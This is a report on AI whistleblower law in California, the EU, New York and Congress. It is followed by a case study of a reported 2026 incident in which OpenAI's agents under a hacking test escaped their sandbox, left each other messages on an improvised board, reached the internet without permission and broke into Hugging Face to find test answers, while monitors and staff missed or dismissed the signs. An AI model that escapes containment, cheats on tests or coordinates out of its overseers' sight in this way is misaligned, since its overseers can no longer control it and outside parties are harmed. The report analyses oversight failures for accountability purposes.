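Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It puts heavier duties on large developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

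SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who works on billing and sees an alarming message in a shared channel probably doesn't. Section 1102.5 still protects him if he reports a violation of the act, but SB 53 doesn't protect him for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

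The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by escaping control. The employee can report such a danger before any incident occurs, but she must connect what she has seen to harm on that scale, which is much easier for a missing bioweapons test than for a chatbot that encourages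 individual users to hurt themselves.

The transparency rules may prove the more useful ground for a report, because they make some of a company's promises legally binding. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that the company skipped a test the framework requires can report a violation without showing that anyone was in danger. The company still controls how much it promises. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the act.

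A covered employee may take her information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include journalists. The company may not punish her for reporting to anyone on the list or use a contract to prevent it.

Large developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. If colleagues identify an employee who made a report, her protection against retaliation still depends on whether she had reasonable cause for that belief.

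The company must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. OpenAI promises less than this to people with safety concerns in its published policy. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

The act requires a company to respond to a warning, but not to heed it. It implies that the company will investigate, but sets no standard for the investigation. A company could arguably comply by writing "still under review" every month, at least until a court decides what makes a process reasonable. It does not have to explain why it rejects a warning, and it can launch the model while the review continues.

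If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask for an injunction before trial, for example to keep her job. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. Its order stays in force during an appeal. The court may also order the company to pay her legal fees.

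The duty to answer is more weakly enforced. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that penalty does not cover violations involving the internal channel. An employee who never received her monthly updates would probably have to bring a case herself, and might have to give up her anonymity to do it.

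There are no public figures yet on how often employees have used these rules. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature an anonymised annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed.

### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The European Union relied more on making dangerous conduct illegal, then applied an existing whistleblower law to it. Its AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A developer that ignores a known danger may therefore be breaking the law even if no one has been hurt.

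The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of a breach through their work. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. They can report a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, even if it is technically lawful.

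The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The feedback must explain what the company has done or plans to do about the report, and why. California's monthly updates come sooner, but the directive's feedback is closer to an answer with reasons. Companies must open the channel to current workers, while national law largely determines whether they must also open it to former workers. Former workers can always report to a public authority.

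It also protects some people who go public. A whistleblower qualifies if an authority received her report and failed to take appropriate action in time. She can go public without first reporting to an authority if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, that the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that it is unlikely to deal with the breach.

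The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions and progress updates through a secure inbox. For about the first eight months, the office promised them confidentiality, but the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet protect them from retaliation if they reported only a breach of the AI Act.

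EU member states put the directive into effect through their own laws, so an engineer in Dublin or Paris can rely on it far more easily than one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The engineer in San Francisco can still send a report to the AI Office, but if she is fired for it, an Irish employment tribunal will probably not be able to get her job back.

### New York and Illinois

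New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it has no whistleblower section of its own.

The omission does limited damage because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They need only a reasonable belief in the danger, which does not have to be illegal or threaten 50 people. The section covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current employees. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but employees must normally try to notify a supervisor before going to a public body. Section 740 is broader than SB 53 in who may report and what they may report, though it does not mention AI or give anyone a right to a reply.

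Illinois also has a general law, the Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith. This protection doesn't depend on SB 315, the state's measure on frontier AI. The Act would also protect employees who report a breach of SB 315, since that would be a violation of state law.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The House version is H.R. 3460. In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and a partner organisation, were still proposing amendments, and there is no sign that either chamber has voted on the bill since. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early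 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will be taking control of both chambers by then, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the US Attorney General or Congress, and no contract could waive their rights. An employee who won a retaliation case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages.

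The bill would cover reports of violations of federal law, and also reports of dangers if they concern the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete these words, because a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. They also point out that federal whistleblower law has never defined an appropriate response. The condition is especially hard on the first person to notice a danger, since the company has not yet had a chance to respond. It is also the closest any of these American texts comes to a legal test of whether a company heeded a warning, and it works against the person who gave the warning. A company could cite a single meeting about the danger in its defence.

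The bill has many gaps. It would not protect someone who reports a breach of SB 53, because it covers only federal law. It also would not clearly protect researchers at independent evaluation organisations, who may see a developer misreport test results but work for the evaluator and often have no contract with the developer. Narrow definitions have excluded many whistleblowers from protection before. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of the public company.

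Money is another gap. Self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. American courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that have yet to vest. If it doesn't, and the rest of an engineer's pay is cash, then double back pay would come to between 86% and 112% of what she actually lost in a year:

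2 × (100% − 57%) = 86%, and 2 × (100% − 44%) = 112%.

The remedy would roughly replace the whistleblower's income, though it sounds like a penalty, and would not cover any rise in the value of her shares. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the legal text and fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation.

They would also have courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, a rule California has already adopted. Visa holders need separate help, since an employer can force a foreign researcher to leave the country by ending her sponsorship. Further amendments would forbid confidentiality agreements that discourage reporting, even unenforceable ones, and would protect people who go public after other channels have failed or when danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that protecting disclosure directly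 to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) closely follows the Grassley bill. It would protect the same groups and offer the same double back pay. However, its definition of an "AI violation" covers violations of federal law but not dangers.

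Section 113 also protects disclosures of the kinds listed in the whistleblower statute for federal civil servants, including disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court would have to decide how a rule about government employees applies to a private company. If it does apply, people reporting a danger would be better off than under the Grassley bill, because they would not have to show that the company had responded badly.

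The draft would also require large developers to hire licensed auditors, who could interview staff and see unredacted records. An employee might see an auditor as an obvious person to tell, but section 113 does not list auditors among the people she can safely report to. Her lawyer might have to argue that an auditor hired by the company counts as someone "working for" it.

Section 121 would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. General laws, such as section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York, would probably still apply. The monthly updates required by SB 53 are more doubtful because the requirement applies only to AI developers, although a court might treat it as a rule about employment. Section 113 would give employees across the country federal protection against retaliation, but it does not require a company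 to reply to anyone, so employees in California would lose their right to an answer if section 121 blocked the updates.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A little over a year after the law passed, the company's proposals for a federal law put it at odds with former allies. On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would require developers to maintain whistleblower protections, publish safety information and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. In return, it would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting.

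*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced that summer, and warned that the draft could forestall stronger regulation later. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was trying to displace important state laws while Republicans still controlled Congress, in exchange for some transparency but little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI found the draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key respects, and noted that a president hostile to one company might abuse strong shutdown powers.

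Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that the draft contradicted Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that statement if it counts as a strong law, but the critics denied that it does.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Congress should override state law on AI safety only with a very strong federal standard, and that national rules made sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents. He said the draft left states free to keep whistleblower laws, protect children and hold companies liable under common law. He promised to clarify that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and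 regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

The assurance about whistleblower laws protects employees less than it suggests. SB 53 lets covered employees report violations of California's transparency rules. If Congress overrode those rules, employees would have few such violations left to report, and to use SB 53 they would have to show a catastrophic danger instead. Section 1102.5 also covers federal law, so they could still report a breach of the new federal duties, but SB 53 would not entitle them to monthly updates about it.

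Anthropic then went further than Cimino had promised. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for federal minimum requirements that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This would address the main complaint about state law if the bill's wording follows the essay. Passing it may be harder, since Cimino had said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

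### How the rules compare

For New York, the table shows section 740, because the RAISE Act adds nothing on whistleblowers.

| | Former employees | Contractors | Danger without illegality | Public disclosure | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk | No | Monthly updates, from large developers |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | In part: conduct that defeats a rule's purpose | Yes, on conditions | Feedback with grounds within three months |
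| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, individuals | Yes | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes | Yes | Probably, by cross-reference | No | No |

### Two people with a warning

Suppose a safety tester at a large developer in San Francisco finds that managers released a model without a cybersecurity test that the company's California framework requires. She is a covered employee, and she has reasonable cause, based on the logs, to believe that the company violated the act. She can report anonymously inside the company and expect an update every month, and the directors must see her report within a quarter. She can also report directly to the Attorney General. If the company works out who she is and fires her, she can ask a court to reinstate her while the case continues.

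A researcher who posts her test logs on X loses the protection of SB 53 and has probably broken her confidentiality agreement. SB 53 also would not protect her if she did the same testing as a contractor. If she worked in Dublin, the company would have up to three months to answer her and would have to give its reasons, and she might be able to go public if the authorities failed to act.

Suppose a researcher left the same company six months ago and posts publicly that its leaders are building systems they cannot control and that people will die. SB 53 does not mention former employees or protect public posts, and the researcher has not identified a specific danger or violation. Any of these problems could defeat a claim under the act. New York's section 740 and the two federal proposals include former employees, but they protect reports to a company or an authority rather than public posts.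 The EU directive can protect a public post, but the researcher would still need information about a breach.

The former researcher may not need much protection, because he has no job to lose and the company would have little basis to sue him over a general opinion that reveals nothing confidential. But none of these laws requires the company to reply to him.

A former researcher would get further with a specific claim. If he knows that managers skipped a required test in March, he can tell California's Attorney General, who can seek a penalty. If he knows of a critical safety incident, he can use the public reporting system that SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up. The office must review incident reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. If it did review his report, the company might have to explain itself to the state. He might never learn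 what the company said, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and gives him no right to hear the outcome.

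## Warnings before the Hugging Face breach, spring and summer 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents running on those models escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

Months earlier, two employees had told executives that nobody was properly monitoring such tests. They described a specific defect, and OpenAI has since published enough about the breach for outsiders to compare their complaint with what happened. The last column of the table gives the time before 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

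| Date | What OpenAI was told or could see | What it did | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before late 2022 | Staff tell leaders and the board that internal security is weak | Restricts access to some sensitive work, at dates it has not published | Years |
| Spring 2026 or earlier | Two employees email executives about poor monitoring of tests | Replies that tests must go ahead quickly | "Months" |
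| 13 May | Agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts and probe the site | Nothing; nobody notices | 59 days |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | No known response | About 46 days |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test can continue | 14 days |
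| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software store | Takes the store offline and blocks the known route; tests resume on 7 July | 6 days |
| July, day not public | The security firm Hacktron reports a way into OpenAI's systems | Objects to the firm's approach, later apologises and pays a reward | Unclear |
| September | The Objective-See Foundation reports a flaw that exposes users' chats | Fixes it after a delay | After the breach |

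### The emails about monitoring

*The New York Times* revealed the emails in late September, in a story that DT Next republished. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. Two employees said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that management had dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

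The public knows about these emails only through the press. The newspaper's reporters saw messages, but their story does not name the senders or the executives who replied, and it dates the exchange only to "months before" the breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that House Democrats who cited the emails in an October letter relied on the newspaper, so the letter is not a second source.

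OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company took any security reports or concerns seriously. He said staff had internal channels for safety issues and that OpenAI had taken immediate action on flaws reported by independent researchers. He acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the remarks the newspaper printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the two employees.

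OpenAI's own account shows that the employees were right about the gap in monitoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the breach. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a similar description that four people who knew OpenAI's procedures gave to Reuters. They said that models under test ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Neither account proves what the executives wrote.

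OpenAI had good reason to switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because testers can't find out how dangerous a model is without letting it try. A monitor that only watches, however, does not lower a model's score. It does take computing power and staff time, and somebody may have to interrupt a test when it raises an alarm. Those demands could have justified a refusal if the executives had weighed them against the risk. The only reason in the reported answer is the release date. That is an odd reason to leave the worst-behaved model unmonitored, since it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, though the emails may have been about other models.

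### The older complaints

Some OpenAI staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, five people said employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", was one of these complaints.

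Most of the warnings concerned theft. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it held much of its most sensitive material elsewhere, under strict controls. Keeping spies out is a different problem from containing an AI agent, so it would be unfair to read every complaint about foreign governments as a prediction of the July breach.

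One reported weakness was much more closely related to the breach. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. It is unclear from the article whether anyone had raised this weakness with management before July. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews but did not say when they began.

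Asked about the view that management had not acted, OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company was among the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". One of Reuters' sources said that in August, after the breach, a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

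### What the test environment showed from May

The earliest known probing of Hugging Face took place on 13 May, but nobody noticed it until September, when Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the evidence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he concluded that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence agreed that this looked like a search for a way in, though they found no sign that it had succeeded. Pusateri said that OpenAI had already disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. OpenAI's August report describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers said that the probing went beyond what the report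 described.

By about 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board that agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. The team had also seen agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had therefore known of the problem since late May. Some of its employees had known, but OpenAI has not said whom the team told or what happened next.

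A month later the security tool raised its alert. Sabin (2026) points out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. Perhaps the alert looked routine, since the test consisted of hacking and even a well-behaved agent might have set it off. But the responders had traced the activity to agents using the message board, which no test required.

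According to OpenAI's August technical report, the leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July, did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. By then an internal team and the responders to the June alert had seen the board. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, was just as uninformed the night before Challenger's launch.

The July responders addressed the problem as they understood it. They took the software store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the supplier about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route and had built a new message board. The repair had closed one hole but had not made the models less inclined to look for others.

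OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly about blame. It wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post that some of them "should have". The second wording, which concedes a failure, fits the dates better. Cris Thomas, who works for the security company Semgrep, was harsher in Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. He argued that humans, not the AI, had lowered the guardrails and decided it was safe to carry on after the warning signs appeared.

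### Researchers who reported flaws from outside

Hacktron's report may have come after the breach, and Objective-See's came two months after it, so neither shows that OpenAI missed a chance to prevent the breach. They do help check Pusateri's statement that the company acted immediately on flaws that outsiders reported.

Hacktron's researchers used an AI model made by Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems. They reported this to OpenAI, whose chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. The company told Reuters that it had thanked them and taken steps against similar attacks.

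The Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on an already compromised device. Patrick Wardle, who works there, said that the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, all of whom responded. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

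Pusateri's claim may be true if the response time is measured from when a report reaches someone who can fix the flaw, but on Wardle's account it is wrong if measured from when the researcher sends the report. The delay came at the first step, getting the report to such a person, and a researcher without friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer.

### What the October replay can show

On 29 October OpenAI described a larger monitoring system that it had tested on the recorded activity from July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach. In August OpenAI had claimed only "more than a day". OpenAI said it believed responders would have had time to interrupt the agents.

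A replay like this can show that the signs were in the records and that software can find them quickly. That rules out the defence that nobody could have detected the escape in time. It also supports the two employees by suggesting that the monitoring they found lacking would have been worth having.

The replay is weaker evidence about what the monitors of spring 2026 would have caught. OpenAI wrote in August that it had improved its monitor's ability to find these behaviours in past runs "using the hindsight of our investigation". The October system probably benefits from the same work, which would give it an advantage over the spring monitors. To judge the executives' decision in the spring, OpenAI would have to run the monitors it had then, unaltered, on the same records. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that the replay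 is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

Replaying one known escape also doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 1,000 tests a week, agents escape in 2 of them, and the monitor catches both. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other tests, responders get about 22 alerts, of which 2 are real. At half an hour each, checking them takes 11 hours. If it wrongly flags 20%, responders get about 202 alerts and need 101 hours, and tired staff will start dismissing alerts without checking them.

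The largest gap was between receiving an alert and making a decision about it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI had a real alert and a correct explanation of where the activity came from, but the test continued. The internal team's observation in late May came about 1,100 hours before the breach, compared with "more than 30 hours" in the replay. If that figure means between 30 and 40 hours, the replay's count starts on 9 or 10 July, after agents had already reached the public internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's August account.

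For that reason, a rule that OpenAI introduced after the breach may matter more than the better monitors. Responders to a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was unsafe.

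Some evidence comes from live use. In September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is a better test than the replay because nobody knew beforehand what the monitors would have to find. But it is a single success, and *The New York Times* reported that a later review had found other unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had not detected.

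If executives had responded to the emails with both monitoring and a duty to stop, they would probably have prevented the breach, especially if OpenAI had stopped the runs in late May. Monitoring alone might have produced just one more alert for somebody to dismiss. The model that did most of the damage was in training during May and June, while the first message board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the cheating it saw again in July, and that this may have made the model more likely to try similar methods. Stopping the runs early could have kept the model from learning to cheat in these ways, but the repairs in early July came too late to prevent it.

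### Grading OpenAI's responses

An automated alert does not need a reply, so the table leaves the third step out for signals that no person sent.

| Warning or signal | Received | Assessed | Answered with reasons | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff complaints about security | Yes, by leaders and the board | Unknown | Unknown | In part; the largest known step came after the breach |
| The two employees' emails (press reports only) | Yes | Unknown | A reply about the schedule, not the risk | No, according to the employees |
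| Probing on 13 May | Not at the time | No | – | No |
| Internal team's observation, late May | By the team, but not by the leaders of the July response | Unknown | Unknown | No known action |
| Alert of 27 June | Yes | Yes, but staff misjudged the danger | – | No; the test continued |
| Takeover found on 5 July | Yes | In part; leaders missed the message board | – | Yes, but tests resumed after two days |
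| Hacktron's report | Yes | Unknown | An objection, then an apology | Yes |
| Objective-See's report | Late | Yes, once it reached engineers | Yes, after private contact | Yes |

The two employees did get an answer, but it did not address what they had said. The newspaper's opening statement that OpenAI ignored them is therefore not strictly accurate. The grade could still change if it turns out that an executive looked into the monitoring and concluded that the sandbox made it unnecessary. That would count as an assessment, though a mistaken one. The emails, with their dates and the names of the tests, would show whether this happened.

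It is also unclear whether the employees took their concern to Compliance, which would at least have had to tell them when its review ended.

That summer, OpenAI voluntarily took a different internal model offline after the model got around its restrictions, and built new safeguards before using it again. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the decision in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* but doubted that catching such attempts one by one could work for long. An OpenAI employee he quotes described the model as "well loved" and said that losing it had slowed the company's own work. Employees were well placed to notice when that model misbehaved because they were using it, whereas the output of the agents in the hacking tests went mostly to a scoring program.

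## Public resignations and the companies' replies, February to October 2026

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about unmonitored tests have stayed anonymous. Other researchers resigned from frontier developers in 2026 and published their reasons under their own names, so each warning is easier to compare with the company's reply.

### Two resignations in February

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. The two best-known departures that month had little in common.

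Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which studied defences against misuse of the company's models. In a resignation letter posted on X on 9 February, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he named no decision in which Anthropic had failed to do so. He made no requests of the company. He planned to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety, which some headlines had called him. The company had little else to answer, though it could have asked him which decisions he had in mind.

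The economist Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI, working partly on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in *The New York Times*. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but thought the revenue would tempt the company to break them later. Among other measures, she proposed that businesses profiting from AI subsidise free access and that an independent body have binding power over the use of people's data.

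OpenAI could have accepted or rejected each proposal. It had promised in January that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. But Hitzig doubted that the company would keep such promises, so repeating them would not have answered her.

### Alex Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop a planned contract with the Pentagon before he quit. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he traces his campaign to January, when officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people. He first objected to Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the department, and later to the Pentagon contract.

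Turner sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of suggested contract language and oversight measures. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Turner's account that Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who did not finish evaluating them before Google signed. Turner resigned in June. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he wrote that Google's contract restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's, and he has said that they did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He added that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign and had largely ignored his warnings that it would.

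In 2018, Hassabis, Jeff Dean and DeepMind pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Writing as turntrout, Turner also asked the signatories who had stayed to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. He quoted Hassabis as claiming that "nothing's changed about our principles", and objected that Hassabis co-wrote the post in which Google dropped its ban on weapons from its published AI principles. The published list did change, though Hassabis may have meant something broader.

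Dean left Google later that summer to start a company. Turner welcomed this but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon contract. He also warned that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private exchanges and should weigh them accordingly. Emails and the date of the signature would show whether his account of the review is right. If it is, Google received the warning at the highest level of DeepMind and began to assess it, but made its decision before the assessment could influence it. OpenAI's published reporting policy would also allow the company to make a decision before it finishes assessing a warning.

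### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, about two weeks after the breach at Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later, and Willison recorded 1,324. Totals in the press differ mostly because journalists checked at different times.

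The letter's signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. They argued that society might need more time to deal with new risks, build safeguards and strengthen oversight, but that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao.

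All the current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 withheld their names. Senior executives signed the 2026 statement, but a copy of the first day's list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 267 anonymous signatures, or 24% of the total. Fear of managers does not easily explain anonymity at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed the same text. Some people may have wanted to avoid journalists.

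OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The letter asked the government to act and did not require any company to slow down.

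Approaching the government first is a sensible response to the danger if slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wanted an agreement like nuclear arms control, with limits on everyone and ways to verify them. A company could show that its endorsement was sincere by letting others test those verification methods on its training runs, which it could do without stopping training.

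### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon, who was not on a safety team, resigned from Anthropic six weeks after the letter. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he knew first-hand how companies make models more capable.

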